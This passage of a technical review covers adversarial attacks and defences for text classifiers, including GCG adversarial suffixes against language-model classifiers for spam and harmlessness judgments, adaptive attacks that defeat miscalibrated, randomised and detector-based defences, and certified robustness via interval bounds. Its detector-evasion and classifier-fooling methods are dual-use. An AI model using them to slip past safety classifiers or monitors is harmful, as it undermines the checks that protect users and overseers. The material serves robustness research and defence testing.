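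*Fast discrete attacks* generate real text but shorten the search. A2T reduces the number of queries by ranking words with a gradient. Ebrahimi and colleagues shortened the search further by applying all of HotFlip's best flips after a single backward pass. They also left out insertions and deletions, which take longer to generate in proportion to the maximum word length. The model trains on texts that an attacker could submit, but each text may be much less damaging than the one a full search would find.

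Attacking only some of the texts and reusing the results also reduces computation. The extreme case is to generate one batch of adversarial examples, add it to the training set and retrain. This takes little compute, but the model can develop new weaknesses. A compromise is to keep a pool of altered texts and add new ones after each round of training.

### When training uses a weaker attack than testing

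Ebrahimi and colleagues compared three of these methods on the character-based news classifier they had attacked with HotFlip. For HotFlip training, they flipped 20% of the characters in each training text, using one gradient to choose all the flips. They trained a second model with Miyato and colleagues' noise, adapted to character embeddings, and a third on random character changes. They then attacked all the models with beam search, using only flips. The last column can be calculated from the other two.

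| Training | Error on clean texts | Attack success rate | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 8.27% | 98.16% | 1.7% |
| Random character changes | 8.60% | 95.63% | 4.0% |
| Embedding noise | 8.03% | 87.43% | 11.6% |
| HotFlip | 7.65% | 69.32% | 28.3% |

Training on real, targeted flips helped much more than random changes or noise, but the attack still succeeded on more than two thirds of the items that the best model had classified correctly. Ebrahimi and colleagues call the remaining error unacceptable and attribute it mainly to the difference between the training and test attacks. The test attack recomputes the gradient after every flip, while the training attack computes it only once, before the first flip. In an item of 200 characters, the training attack therefore chooses all 40 flips using the gradient for the original text, and the larger number of flips doesn't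 make up for the poorer choices.

This explanation is plausible, but it was not tested by training a model with the beam search. Part of the weakness could also come from the network, which was small by current standards and was trained only on these news items.

### When the attacker uses a different kind of change

Even a strong inner attack covers only the changes it is allowed to make. In *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS*, Salman, Islam and colleagues (2026) tested how far training on some changes protects against others. They trained BERT to recognise spam in a collection of 67,010 text messages, set aside 300 spam messages and altered them in nine ways. They then retrained one copy of the model on examples of all nine changes and another on only two, inserted letters and invisible characters. Both sets of examples came from altering 10% of the spam messages. The figures are the shares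 of the altered spam that each model still recognised.

| Change to the message | No adversarial training | Trained on two changes | Trained on all nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.0% | 99.7% | 97.9% |
| Inserted letter* | 96.9% | 99.5% | 99.7% |
| Invisible characters* | 94.9% | 98.7% | 94.6% |
| Inserted space | 94.1% | 96.4% | 98.7% |
| Deleted letter | 95.2% | 98.5% | 98.7% |
| Swapped letters | 95.9% | 99.2% | 99.5% |
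| Similar-looking digit or symbol | 96.4% | 99.5% | 99.2% |
| Replaced word | 97.2% | 99.2% | 98.9% |
| Changed display order | 86.5% | 94.2% | 98.2% |
| Look-alike letter from another script | 41.3% | 79.7% | 99.5% |

*Used to train the model in the middle column.

The model trained on two changes was at most 2.3 percentage points behind the model trained on all nine when tested on the five ordinary edits that the first model was not trained on. It was 19.8 points behind on look-alike letters, such as a Cyrillic "а", which looks like a Latin "a" to a reader but is a different character to a program. Salman and colleagues conclude that training on some changes protects against others in the same family, but not fully against a family that works differently.

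A large gap clearly remains for look-alike letters, but the contrast with the other edits is less clear, because the original model already recognised at least 94% of the messages with ordinary edits and had little room to improve. Training on two changes closed half of the gap for inserted spaces (2.3 of 4.6 points) and two thirds of the gap for look-alike letters (38.4 of 58.2 points). By that measure, protection carried over to look-alike letters, the unfamiliar change, at least as well as to inserted spaces. The spam filter still missed one in five messages altered with look-alike letters, so the protection was inadequate.

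The protocol also limits what can be concluded from the scores. Salman and colleagues tested the retrained models on messages altered beforehand and did not run a new search against each model, so an attacker who adapts might do better. With 300 messages, chance could explain differences of two or three points, but not one of 20. Some results do not fit a sample of that size, since 99.5% would be 298.5 messages. Salman and colleagues also write in one passage that the messages used in the full retraining came from the test set, and in another that they came from the training set. If they came from the test set, the model in the last column may have been trained on about a tenth of the 300 messages, which would inflate its scores and the 19.8-point gap.

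The obvious remedy is to train on every known kind of change. Ahmed and colleagues trained five Bangla sentiment models on examples from all the attacks in their study, and compared this with training on paraphrases or back-translations alone. The combined training gave the lowest average success rate for each of the main attacks, but the differences were small. The word-substitution attack BAE succeeded 56.2% of the time after training on paraphrases, 54.8% after back-translations and 51.7% after the combined training. The choice of model mattered more. Averaged over the three kinds of training, BAE's success rate ranged from 40.2% against MuRIL, which was trained on many Indian languages, to 64.2% against BanglishBERT.

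All these models had some adversarial training, including those that BAE attacked with an overall success rate of 54.2%. Ahmed and colleagues did not report the same test on models without adversarial training, so their results cannot show how much the defence helped. They also trained each model with only one random seed.

### Whether larger language models are harder to fool

BERT has about a hundred million parameters, but engineers now also build classifiers from language models with billions. These larger models might resist attacks better simply because they have learned more about language. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, tested this on two families of models. The ten Pythia models were all trained on the same 300 billion tokens of text. Qwen2.5 is more recent and was trained on up to 18 trillion. To turn each model into a classifier,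 they replaced its final layer, which normally predicts the next token, with one that scores two classes, then trained the model on 20,000 labelled examples. The classifiers have 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters for Pythia, and about 0.5 to 14 billion for Qwen2.5.

The table lists the six tasks and the accuracy of the smallest and largest classifiers on unaltered texts. Each accuracy is the lowest from several training runs.

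| Task | Decision | Pythia 7.6M / 11.6B | Qwen2.5 0.5B / 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | Is this email spam? | 98.0% / 99.0% | 99.5% / 99.5% |
| IMDB | Is this film review positive? | 86.1% / 95.5% | 95.0% / 96.5% |
| Helpful | In which of two conversations is the assistant more helpful? | 60.9% / 60.9% | 67.0% / 71.0% |
| Harmless | In which is it more harmless? | 59.4% / 68.8% | 66.8% / 71.0% |
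| PasswordMatch | Are two passwords the same? | 99.5% / 99.5% | – |
| WordLength | Is the first word at least as long as the second? | 87.6% / 96.0% | – |

All three attacks add tokens to the end of the text and leave the rest unchanged. RandomToken tries random groups of ten tokens. GCG (greedy coordinate gradient) also adds ten tokens but improves them over several rounds. In each round, it uses gradients to shortlist single-token changes, as HotFlip does, then tests 128 of them and keeps the best. BEAST adds 25 tokens, one at a time, using beam search without gradients.

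The additions are usually visible nonsense, such as "honesty debtors rheumatoid stick wretched" at the end of a work email. Howe and colleagues checked a sample by hand to confirm that the correct labels had not changed, except in the two artificial tasks, where the instructions tell the model to ignore any added text. Some labels are still debatable. In one Harmless example, "They say you're too moronic" appears directly after the assistant's last reply in the conversation labelled more harmless, and a reader who takes those words as the assistant's could reasonably choose the other conversation.

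Without adversarial training, larger models were more robust on some tasks but not on others. On IMDB, ten rounds of GCG flipped nearly all of the smallest Pythia model's correct answers and fewer than 20% of the largest model's. On Spam, the attack succeeded more often against a Pythia model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million. On WordLength, size made no apparent difference. Larger Qwen2.5 models were somewhat more robust on IMDB and Harmless but not on Spam, and there was no clear trend on Helpful.

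Robustness in these results does not track accuracy on unaltered text. Every Spam classifier labelled at least 98% of the unaltered emails correctly, yet the larger ones were not reliably harder to fool. The Helpful results are the least informative about robustness, because guessing gives 50% accuracy and the Pythia models may reach only about 61%. Many of their correct answers are probably so marginal that any change could flip them.

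More computation helped the attacker much more regularly. Howe and colleagues plotted the attack success rate ρ against the attacker's compute κ and fitted curves of the form

log₁₀(ρ / (1 − ρ)) = a log₁₀ κ + b

The odds of success, ρ / (1 − ρ), therefore grow in proportion to κ^a. If *a* were 0.5, a hundred times as much compute would multiply the odds by ten and raise a success rate of 2% to about 17%. Larger models usually had a lower *a*, which makes extra compute less useful against them, but BEAST on Spam showed the opposite trend in both model families.

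### What adversarial training adds at each size

Howe and colleagues then trained these classifiers in rounds. In each round, they attacked 200 texts with GCG, added the attacked texts to a pool, and trained the model on 1,000 examples from the pool and the original data. Attacked texts could make up to 80% of the 1,000, and after the first few rounds they favoured recent attacked texts and those with a high loss. As the models became more robust, an attack of fixed strength rarely succeeded, so they increased the number of GCG iterations from 8 to 64 during training.

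On several tasks, the attack success rate fell from over 90% to under 20% after five rounds of training, which used only 1,000 attacked texts. With more training, it fell below 5% for every model size. The models also resisted GCG when it ran for 128 rounds, twice the maximum used in training. This is much better than HotFlip training achieved in 2018. The stronger inner attack probably contributed, but the task is also easier because the original text remains intact, so the classifier can succeed by learning to ignore what follows it. HotFlip can alter any word on which the decision depends.

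Larger models needed fewer attacked examples than smaller ones to reach the same robustness, but they used more computation in total because each example takes more computation to attack and to train on. All sizes improved at about the same rate, so a large model that started out more robust than the small ones stayed ahead but did not increase its lead.

The protection also carried over to some new attacks:

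| Trained against | Tested against | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GCG at the end | BEAST at the end | All sizes became more robust |
| RandomToken at the end | GCG at the end | Success fell from over 95% to under 75% for small Pythia models, and large ones gained less |
| GCG at the end | GCG 90% of the way through | Larger models kept most of their protection, while small ones gained it slowly or levelled off |
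| GCG at the end | GCG at the start | No size had reliable protection |

The last two rows describe Pythia on Spam. During training, the added tokens were always at the end, and the training helped less the further the attack moved from there. Larger models were more robust to a small move, which suggests that they had learned more than to ignore the last ten tokens. But moving the same kind of nonsense to the start defeated all of them. Howe and colleagues ran the test at the start with only one random seed because it takes a lot of computation. When tokens are added at the end, a program can reuse its calculations for the unchanged text before them, but when the change is at the start, it has to recompute everything.

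The attacks cover only one kind of perturbation set, which does not include word replacements or misspellings. Howe and colleagues do cite a 2024 study that found larger models somewhat more robust to word substitutions. The classifiers were also each trained to make a single decision, and a much larger general model that classifies by following written instructions may behave differently.

### How attacker and defender budgets trade off

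Howe and colleagues also measured how much compute an attacker needs to keep a success rate of 2% as the defender trains for longer. On a log-log plot of attack compute against training compute, a slope of 1 means that the attacker must double the attack's compute whenever the defender doubles the training compute. With a slope of 0.5, the attacker only has to double it each time the defender quadruples the training compute. For Pythia on Spam, the slope was below 1 at every model size. The slopes were even less favourable to the defender when the attack differed from the one used in training.

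However, for the same amount of training compute, larger models took more compute to attack. Howe and colleagues suggest that if this trend continues, attacking a large enough model will eventually take more compute than defending it. They are extrapolating from models of up to 11.6 billion parameters and one main defence. They note that other defences could change the slopes of these trends, such as training methods that find attacked examples with less compute by searching the model's internal representations instead of real tokens.

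The defender's budget covers training, which happens once, while the attacker's covers an attack on a single text. An attacker with a thousand messages would need a thousand times that budget, unless one universal trigger worked on many of them. The defender's budget leaves out running a larger classifier on every legitimate message. A slope below 1 therefore means only that a larger training budget raises the budget an attacker needs by too little for the defender to keep pace. It does not mean that attacks take fewer resources in total than training.

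### Errors on unaltered texts

Adversarial training did not greatly reduce accuracy on unaltered texts in these studies, and sometimes raised it. HotFlip training lowered the error rate on unaltered news items from 8.27% to 7.65%, or about 47 fewer errors in 7,600 items. Howe and colleagues' classifiers usually kept or improved their accuracy, perhaps because each round of training also included original examples.

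But a classifier's overall accuracy can barely change while one kind of error becomes much more common. Training on all nine changes lowered the accuracy of Salman and colleagues' spam filter only from 99.33% to 98.93%, on a test set with equal numbers of spam and legitimate messages. The share of legitimate messages it marked as spam rose from 0.30% to 0.82%. If 5% of incoming messages are spam, about one in seven flagged messages is legitimate, compared with one in 18 before the training.

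Salman and colleagues also combined the model trained on two changes with two other classifiers and marked a message as spam if any of the three did. This raised detection of spam with look-alike letters from 79.7% to 88.6%, but it also marked 2.94% of legitimate messages as spam. If 5% of messages were spam, more than a third of the flagged messages would be legitimate. A defence that flags more messages will catch more altered spam even if it is no better at telling spam from legitimate text, so testers should report both kinds of error.

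### Why a low attack success rate is not a guarantee

The min-max objective would guarantee robustness for a training text if the inner search found the true maximum loss and that loss was below 0.69. In practice, training isn't certain to meet either condition, and it doesn't search the perturbation sets of new texts. A low attack success rate after training can mean that few adversarial examples remain, or that the test attack searches the same parts of the perturbation set as the training attack. A new attack designed for the trained model can help distinguish between these explanations.

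## Attacking a defended classifier again

A defence can make an attack fail without removing the adversarial examples, because a search that worked well on the original model may work badly on the defended one. In an *adaptive attack*, the attacker knows the defence and adjusts the search to it.

### Replaying old adversarial texts

The easiest way to test a defence is to reuse the altered texts that fooled the undefended model. This test is weak because every edit was chosen for its effect on the old model. It amounts to a transfer attack with the old model as the surrogate. Many altered texts fail to transfer even between undefended models, so a defended model will classify some of the reused texts correctly just because it is a different model.

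Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, replayed texts in this way. They used TextFooler to alter short film reviews, cutting the accuracy of DeBERTa, a relative of BERT, from 89.0% to 17.8%. They then gave the same altered reviews to a DeBERTa model trained with DDi-AT, a form of adversarial training from image research. It labelled 52.5% of them correctly, which looks like a threefold gain.

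Running TextFooler afresh against the new model left accuracy at 56.5%, so the new attack did worse than the old texts. This is a warning sign, because an attack that can query its target should normally do better than one that cannot. Something was interfering with the search, and once Raina and colleagues corrected for it, the same attack reduced accuracy to 18.4%.

### Scores that hide the effect of an edit

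The interference came from the model's confidence. A model is well *calibrated* if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. A developer can change the confidence without changing the answers by dividing every score by a temperature T before the softmax, as GBDA does with its noisy entries.

The invented World story from the start has scores of 2.0, 1.5, 0.5 and −0.5. At T = 1, an edit that lowers the World score to 1.7 reduces its probability from 52% to 45%, so a query attack would keep it. At T = 0.01, the probability is so close to 1 before and after the edit that a computer using single precision stores it as exactly 1 both times. The edit still brings the text closer to a flip, but the attack cannot detect this. A very high temperature has a similar effect because it makes all the probabilities nearly equal.

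Raina and colleagues made an undefended model overconfident in this way, without retraining it. TextFooler's ranking of the words in a review then had an average correlation of only 0.29 with its ranking at the normal temperature. With two classes, exact arithmetic would give the same order at any temperature, so rounding probably caused the difference. The table gives accuracy under TextFooler before and after recalibration.

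| Model | Unaltered reviews | Attacked as supplied | Attacked after recalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 89.0% | 17.8% | 17.8% |
| Undefended, made overconfident | 89.0% | 54.4% | 17.8% |
| DDi-AT | 87.9% | 56.5% | 18.4% |
| Embedding noise, with gradient normalisation | 88.6% | 58.0% | 17.7% |
| Embedding noise, without it | 88.2% | 19.9% | 19.9% |
| Misspelled copies added to the training data | 87.1% | 22.4% | 22.4% |

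The tester recalibrates a model by choosing the temperature that gives the lowest loss on a set of labelled texts, then attacks the model at that temperature. Dividing all the scores by the same positive number doesn't change their order, so any text that fools the recalibrated model also fools the original. The second row is therefore a clear case of false robustness, since that model gives exactly the same answers as the undefended one.

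Developers can produce this effect by accident. Raina and colleagues traced the overconfidence of DDi-AT to gradient normalisation, a step that rescales the gradients during training, and found that the same step made other methods look robust too. The last two rows, by contrast, show small gains that remain after recalibration. The overconfidence is hard to detect from average confidence on unaltered reviews, which was 97.1% for the undefended model and almost 100% for DDi-AT. The difference was larger on texts altered by the PWWS attack, where the undefended model averaged 86.0% and DDi-AT 99.9%.

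Recalibration was less reliable for underconfident models. On one of these, accuracy under DeepWordBug, an attack that misspells words, stayed at 31.5% after recalibration. Searching directly for the temperature at which the attack did the most damage lowered accuracy to 22.0%, close to the normal model's 20.1%. This search takes many more queries because it repeats the attack at each temperature.

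Temperature can also help the defender if it is applied during training. At a training temperature of 200, the model must produce widely separated scores to lower the loss. For a model trained on unaltered reviews, this raised accuracy under TextFooler from 18.8% to 26.8%, measured after recalibration, and lowered accuracy on unaltered reviews by one percentage point. The gain is much smaller than the illusory gains, but an attacker cannot remove it by rescaling the scores.

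### Defences that answer at random

Some defences randomly alter each submitted text before classifying it, for example by hiding a few words. The same text then gets a different score each time, so an attack that compares single queries will often follow noise. Raina and colleagues note that research on images had already identified random gradients as a source of false security.

An attacker can reduce the randomness in a defended classifier's scores by averaging over repeated queries. Suppose that the score of a text varies with a standard deviation of 0.10 from query to query, and that an edit lowers its average by 0.02. If the attacker submits each version once, the edited text gets the lower score only about 56% of the time. With 200 queries for each version, the noise in the averages shrinks by a factor of √200, or about 14, and the comparison is right about 98% of the time. The defence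 has made the attack require 200 times as many queries without removing any adversarial examples. A tester with access to the program can avoid many of these queries by using the same random choices for both versions.

Randomness can also make a classifier look worse than it is. If the classifier mislabels a text 5% of the time by chance, an attacker who submits 60 harmless variants has a 95% chance of getting at least one wrong label. The tester should resubmit each apparent adversarial example many times and count it only if the error persists.

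Many random defences classify a batch of altered copies and let them vote, in some cases to support a proof of robustness. Voting removes most of the noise, but it also hides the scores. If all 100 copies vote for World, an edit that weakens every one of them slightly still leaves the vote at 100 to 0. Li, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Searching for an Effective Defender*, measured the effect by averaging the copies' scores instead of counting votes. They used SAFER, which swaps random words for synonyms, and RanMASK, which hides random words. These are accuracies under TextFooler on AG News, where undefended BERT kept 19.1%:

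| Defence | Votes counted | Scores averaged |
|---|---|---|
| SAFER | 78.6% | 31.8% |
| RanMASK, 5% of words hidden | 68.6% | 21.5% |
| RanMASK, 90% of words hidden | 47.9% | 37.9% |

Counting votes reverses the ranking of SAFER and the heavier version of RanMASK. Li and colleagues attribute the advantage of voting to its hindering attacks that need scores, and recommend averaged scores for comparing defences. However, averaging also changes how the classifier decides, so some of the gap between the columns may be real robustness. To separate real robustness from the hindrance to attacks, a tester could find adversarial texts using the averaged scores and submit them to the voting classifier, as Raina and colleagues tested the original model on texts found at another temperature.

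### Defences that know the attacker's word list

A defence against word substitution is often trained on synonyms from a list. If the attack takes its replacements from the same list, the test covers only swaps the defence was trained on. Li and colleagues removed this advantage when they compared ten existing defences and one of their own. The attackers took synonyms from counter-fitted embeddings, while the defenders had to use ordinary embeddings. Every attack could try at most 50 candidates per word, change at most 30% of the words in a news item or 10% in an IMDB review, and make at most 50 queries per word of text. The altered text also had to have a similarity of at least 0.84 to the original, as measured by a sentence encoder.

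Under TextFooler on AG News, three of the defences were much less accurate when they did not use the attacker's synonym list. SAFER's accuracy fell from 46.6% to 31.8%. DNE and ASCC, which train on the convex hull of a word's synonyms, fell from 44.9% to 28.7% and from 39.0% to 28.2%, respectively. Each defence lost more than half of its gain over undefended BERT. Even the lower figures may overstate the defences' robustness, because the attacker's list contained 73% of the defenders' synonyms for words that appeared in both lists.

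Li and colleagues call access to the attacker's list unrealistic, since a defender cannot dictate which synonyms an attacker uses. The higher figures are still valid for the perturbation set the list defines, but it is misleading to read them as robustness to synonyms in general.

### Detectors that flag altered text

Instead of making the classifier robust, a defender can add a detector that flags suspicious texts for rejection or review. RTD-Guard, the detector that Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) describe, uses a language model called ELECTRA. During its training, a small network replaces some words in ordinary sentences, and ELECTRA learns to pick out the replacements. Word-substitution attacks leave similar traces, so Zhu and colleagues use ELECTRA without further training:

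1. ELECTRA estimates for each token how likely it is to be a replacement.
2. RTD-Guard masks the five most suspicious tokens.
3. It queries the classifier on the text before and after masking.
4. It flags the text if the probability of the original answer has shifted by more than about 0.3.

In one news item, an attack changed "fraud squad chief" to "hoax battalion leiter", and the classifier's prediction changed from Sci/Tech to World, with 54% confidence. Masking the suspicious tokens restored the Sci/Tech prediction, with 96% confidence. Masking should affect the classifier's output less when the text is unaltered, because ELECTRA tends to pick out names and rare words in such text. A detector that masks the words most important to the classifier may instead remove the adjectives that make a review positive.

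Zhu and colleagues tested RTD-Guard against four word-level attacks on BERT classifiers for three datasets. With the threshold set to flag 10% of unaltered texts, it detected between 96.3% and 100% of the altered ones. It needs only two queries per text, but the whole process, including ELECTRA's computation, took four times as long as classification alone (35.3 seconds against 8.9 for 2,444 texts). None of the attacks was designed to evade the detector. An adaptive attack would favour replacements that ELECTRA scores as natural, or push the text far enough past the decision boundary that masking five tokens does not restore the original prediction.

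Changing the attack can weaken a detector that learns from examples. In *Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS)*, Tuck and Verma (2026) mask important words one at a time and train a small network on how far each mask moves the text's internal representation. Detection accuracy averages over 85%, as they claim, but is lower than that in 5 of their 18 combinations of dataset, model and attack. When they trained the detector on DeepWordBug's misspellings and tested it on BERT-ATTACK's word swaps, its F1 score, which combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct, dropped from 0.943 to 0.649.

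Even a detector that keeps its accuracy can be of little use when attacks are rare. If *p* is the share of incoming texts that are attacks, *d* the share of attacks detected and *f* the share of ordinary texts flagged by mistake, then

share of flagged texts that are attacks = p·d / (p·d + (1 − p)·f)

If 1% of 10,000 texts are attacks, a detector that catches 90% of attacks and flags 5% of ordinary texts will flag 90 attacks and 495 ordinary texts. Only about 15% of the flagged texts are then attacks. On a test set with equal numbers of attacks and ordinary texts, the figure would be about 95%. For half the flagged texts to be attacks at a 1% attack rate, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.9%. At the 10% false-alarm rate used in RTD-Guard's tests, only about 9% of flagged texts would be attacks at that 1% attack rate, even if the detector caught 97.5% of attacks.

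### Attacks that set off the alarm

An attacker can also try to make people distrust the detector. Rusert (2025), in *RedHerring Attack*, imagines moderators who review posts the detector has flagged. If they keep finding that the classifier labelled these posts correctly, they may stop trusting the detector or switch it off. RedHerring finds the words that matter most to the classifier and inserts words suggested by BERT next to them. It looks for insertions that trigger the detector but leave the classifier's label correct.

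Rusert tested RedHerring on three detectors. One of them, FGWS, replaces rare words with common synonyms and flags a text if the classifier's confidence drops. On AG News, it flagged 17% of unaltered items on average and 65% after RedHerring's insertions. Over all four datasets, the share of texts that were not flagged fell by 62 percentage points for FGWS and by 39 for each of the other two. The classifiers became slightly more accurate, because the attack rejects insertions that would cause an error.

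Rusert counts all these alarms as mistakes. They are literally correct, since someone did alter the text, but they do not help a moderator looking for misclassified posts. In a small study, three annotators who saw both programs' outputs agreed with the detector on 41% of RedHerring texts, compared with 87% of unaltered ones.

Training the detector WDR on RedHerring texts helped little when Rusert ran the attack again. With RoBERTa as the classifier, WDR left 16.4% of the new texts unflagged, up from 11.0% before the training. A simpler remedy is to ignore the detector's flags when the classifier is very confident. With a cut-off of about 90%, FGWS correctly left 83% of RedHerring's AG News texts unflagged instead of 35%, while its detection of PWWS attacks fell from 97% to 89%. But this remedy assumes that attacks stop just past the decision boundary. An attack can also push a classifier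 into very confident errors, as HotFlip did, and the detector's flags on those texts would be ignored.

### Checks before reporting a result

A tester should first raise the attack's budget in steps and plot the model's remaining accuracy. More queries, more candidates per word and more changed words should all flip more predictions. In Li and colleagues' tests on undefended BERT, accuracy kept falling up to about 50 candidates per word and then levelled off. If the curve for a defended model is flat from the start, the search is probably getting no useful signal.

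Next, the tester removes all limits on the attack, including those that preserve the text's meaning. An attacker who may replace every word can turn any review into one with the opposite sentiment, so the attack should succeed almost every time, and it is faulty if it does not. The resulting texts cannot be used to measure robustness.

Adding the defence should also not widen the gap between the success rates of gradient and query attacks on the same perturbation set. A gap can exist without a defence, since HotFlip found far fewer flips than a greedy search on an undefended RoBERTa. But if gradient attacks stop working once the defence is in place, while query attacks or replayed texts still succeed, the defence has probably hidden the gradients.

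At least one attack should be adaptive and target the whole system. If the system includes a detector, an attack succeeds only when it changes the classifier's prediction and avoids detection, so the search has to pursue both aims together. Several attacks are better than one, because defences rank differently under different attacks. On AG News, Li and colleagues' own defence, FreeLB++, ranked first against TextFooler with 51.5% accuracy under attack, but against BERT-ATTACK it kept only 41.8%, while RanMASK kept 49.5%. When several attacks are used, the tester should count a text as correct under attack only if every attack failed on it. Two attacks that each leave 60 of 100 texts correctly classified may together leave as few as 20.

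## Proving robustness to word substitutions with interval bounds

A proof of robustness has to cover all the allowed versions of a text at once. Giving a word and its synonyms the same embedding would achieve this, but Jia and colleagues found that chains of synonyms would then put "good" and "bad" in one group of 19,122 words. Of the other words in their vocabulary of 50,000, 24,389 have no allowed substitutes, and only 6,489 are in smaller groups, where a shared embedding might do little harm.

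Interval bound propagation (IBP) lets every word keep its own embedding. For each number the network calculates, IBP finds lower and upper bounds that hold for every text in the perturbation set. Jia and colleagues adapted the method from image recognition, where each pixel can vary within a small interval, to lists of substitute words.

### From word lists to boxes

For the word at position *i*, the tester looks at one coordinate of the embedding at a time and takes the smallest and largest values among the admissible words S(x, i):

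lower_ij = min φ(w)_j and upper_ij = max φ(w)_j, over all words w in S(x, i)

Here φ(w)_j is coordinate *j* of the embedding of word *w*. Together, the intervals form a box around the embeddings of the word and its substitutes. If "good" has the embedding (2, 1) and its only substitute, "fine", has (1, 0), the box runs from 1 to 2 in the first coordinate and from 0 to 1 in the second. The box also contains points, such as (2, 0), that are not the embedding of either word. These extra points can make a proof harder to complete, but they cannot make it wrong, because a statement that holds for the whole box also holds for the two words in it.

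The lists have to be fixed in advance. The original GeneticAttack looks up neighbours again after every swap, so one swap can change which others are allowed, and a word replaced repeatedly can drift from its original meaning. Jia and colleagues define all the lists from the original text and allow one replacement per position.

### Carrying the bounds through the network

Each layer's bounds follow from those of the layer before. Most of the work in a neural network consists of weighted sums, z = Σ a_k x_k + b, with fixed weights a_k. If each input x_k has an interval with midpoint m_k and half-width r_k, then

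midpoint of z = Σ a_k m_k + b

half-width of z = Σ |a_k| r_k

Let z = 2x₁ − 3x₂ + 1, with x₁ between 1 and 2 and x₂ between 0 and 1. The interval for z has midpoint 2.5 and half-width 1 + 1.5 = 2.5, so z lies between 0 and 5. The lower bound occurs at the smallest x₁ and the largest x₂, because x₂ has a negative weight.

The rectified linear unit, max(0, u), never decreases as u increases, so applying it to each end of an interval gives the ends of the new interval. For example, the interval from −1 to 3 becomes 0 to 3. The same rule works for other functions that never decrease, such as the sigmoid and the hyperbolic tangent.

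These two rules are enough for simple networks, but an LSTM also multiplies pairs of calculated numbers, because its gates control how much of the earlier text to keep. The smallest and largest products always occur at endpoints of the two intervals, so only the four combinations of endpoints need checking. If one number lies between −1 and 2 and the other between 3 and 4, the four products are −3, −4, 6 and 8, so the product lies between −4 and 8.

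Attention, the operation at the core of transformers, uses a softmax to decide how much weight each word gets. A word's weight is largest when its own score is at its upper bound and every other score is at its lower bound:

upper bound for weight c = exp(u_c) / (exp(u_c) + Σ exp(l_j)), summed over all j other than c

The lower bound on a weight uses the lowest value of its own score and the highest values of the other scores. If the first score is between 1 and 2 and the second is between 0 and 1, the first weight is between 50% and 88%.

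At the end, every class score has its own interval, and

margin ≥ lower bound of the correct class − highest upper bound of any other class

If this number is positive, every version of the text gets the correct label, so the text is certified. Suppose the bounds for a World story are 1.6 to 2.4 for World and 1.1 to 1.5 for Sci/Tech, and the other two classes stay below 1. The margin is then at least 1.6 − 1.5 = 0.1, so no combination of the allowed swaps can change the label. If the upper bound for Sci/Tech were 1.7, the calculation would not settle whether the swaps could change the label.

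### Where the bounds become loose

Suppose a classifier adds up the word vectors of a phrase to get two numbers, h₁ and h₂, and calls the phrase positive if

score = max(0, h₁) − max(0, h₂)

is above zero. "Good" may become "fine", as before, and "film", with the embedding (1, 1), may become "movie", with (2, 2).

| Phrase | h₁ | h₂ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| good film | 3 | 2 | +1 |
| good movie | 4 | 3 | +1 |
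| fine film | 2 | 1 | +1 |
| fine movie | 3 | 2 | +1 |

The classifier is right on all four phrases by the same margin. IBP uses only the separate ranges of h₁ (2 to 4) and h₂ (1 to 3), so its lower bound for the score is 2 − 3 = −1, and it cannot certify robustness. This bound combines the h₁ of "fine film" with the h₂ of "good movie", although no single phrase has both values. In the real phrases, h₁ and h₂ rise and fall together, and separate intervals do not capture this relationship.

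The bound becomes exact if the network represents each word by the difference between its two coordinates. This difference is 1 for both "good" and "fine" and 0 for both "film" and "movie", so every phrase totals 1. The words and the classifier's answers are unchanged, but the swaps now have no effect on the number that determines the label.

The order of the steps also affects the bound. If the tester draws the boxes around the original vectors and then takes the difference, "good" and "fine" get the interval from 0 to 2, "film" and "movie" get −1 to 1, and the lower bound of the total is again −1.

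The bounds also get looser with depth. If the absolute values of the weights in each sum add up to 2 and all inputs have the same half-width, every layer doubles that half-width. After ten such layers, the intervals are 1,024 times as wide as at the start, even if the real values hardly vary. An LSTM that reads a review of several hundred words performs several hundred steps, and its bounds can widen at each one.

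### Training for the proof

A network trained in the usual way has no reason to keep these intervals narrow. Jia and colleagues therefore include the worst loss that the intervals permit in the training objective:

(1 − α) × loss on the original text + α × upper bound on the loss

The upper bound on the worst-case loss comes from the same kind of calculation as the network's ordinary output, so IBP training can lower it directly by gradient descent. Adversarial training instead lowers an underestimate of the worst-case loss. A text is certified once the upper bound on its loss falls below 0.69.

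Starting with full-sized boxes can make the objective hard to optimise, so Jia and colleagues widen them gradually. Each box starts with only the original embedding inside, and its sides move outwards in proportion until it reaches full size. In the example, the first coordinate of "good" begins at 2, widens to 1.5–2 halfway through, and ends at 1–2. On 1,000 development reviews from IMDB, with α held fixed, gradual widening raised certified accuracy from 65.3% to 74.5% for a convolutional network (CNN), which applies the same small filters to every run of neighbouring words. The gain was 3.5 percentage points for a simpler network that averages the word vectors and 1.0 for an LSTM. Raising α gradually as well gave slightly lower certified accuracy than keeping it fixed.

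The network must also be able to rearrange the word vectors, as in the example with the difference. Jia and colleagues pass each pretrained vector through a learned layer before drawing the box. Without that layer, or with the box drawn before it, their CNN reached at most 52.2% certified accuracy on the development reviews, where guessing would score 50%. Relative to the spread of the whole vocabulary, the boxes became narrower for 78.2% of the words that have neighbours after IBP training, compared with 54.5% after normal training.

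Training for certificates can also encourage a network to rely on words that have no substitutes, which would make it easy to certify without making it robust in any useful sense. Words outside the 50,000-word vocabulary never have substitutes, and Jia and colleagues removed them from the IMDB reviews. But the 24,389 words without neighbours stayed in the vocabulary, and a network could still gain certificates by relying on those.

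### Results on film reviews

Jia and colleagues used 1,000 IMDB test reviews to compare three kinds of training. Each cell of the table gives accuracy under a genetic attack, followed by certified accuracy, so robust accuracy lies between the two.

| Training | Averaged word vectors | CNN | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 9.6% / 0.8% | 7.9% / 0.1% | 6.9% / 0.0% |
| With randomly reworded copies | 34.6% / 3.5% | 35.2% / 0.3% | 33.0% / 0.0% |
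| IBP | 70.5% / 68.9% | 75.0% / 74.2% | 64.7% / 63.0% |

IBP training roughly doubles accuracy under attack compared with random rewording and nearly closes the gap between the two bounds. IBP is very loose on networks trained without it, so the low certified accuracies in the first two rows do not show that those networks fail on nearly every review. The attack does show this for the normally trained networks.

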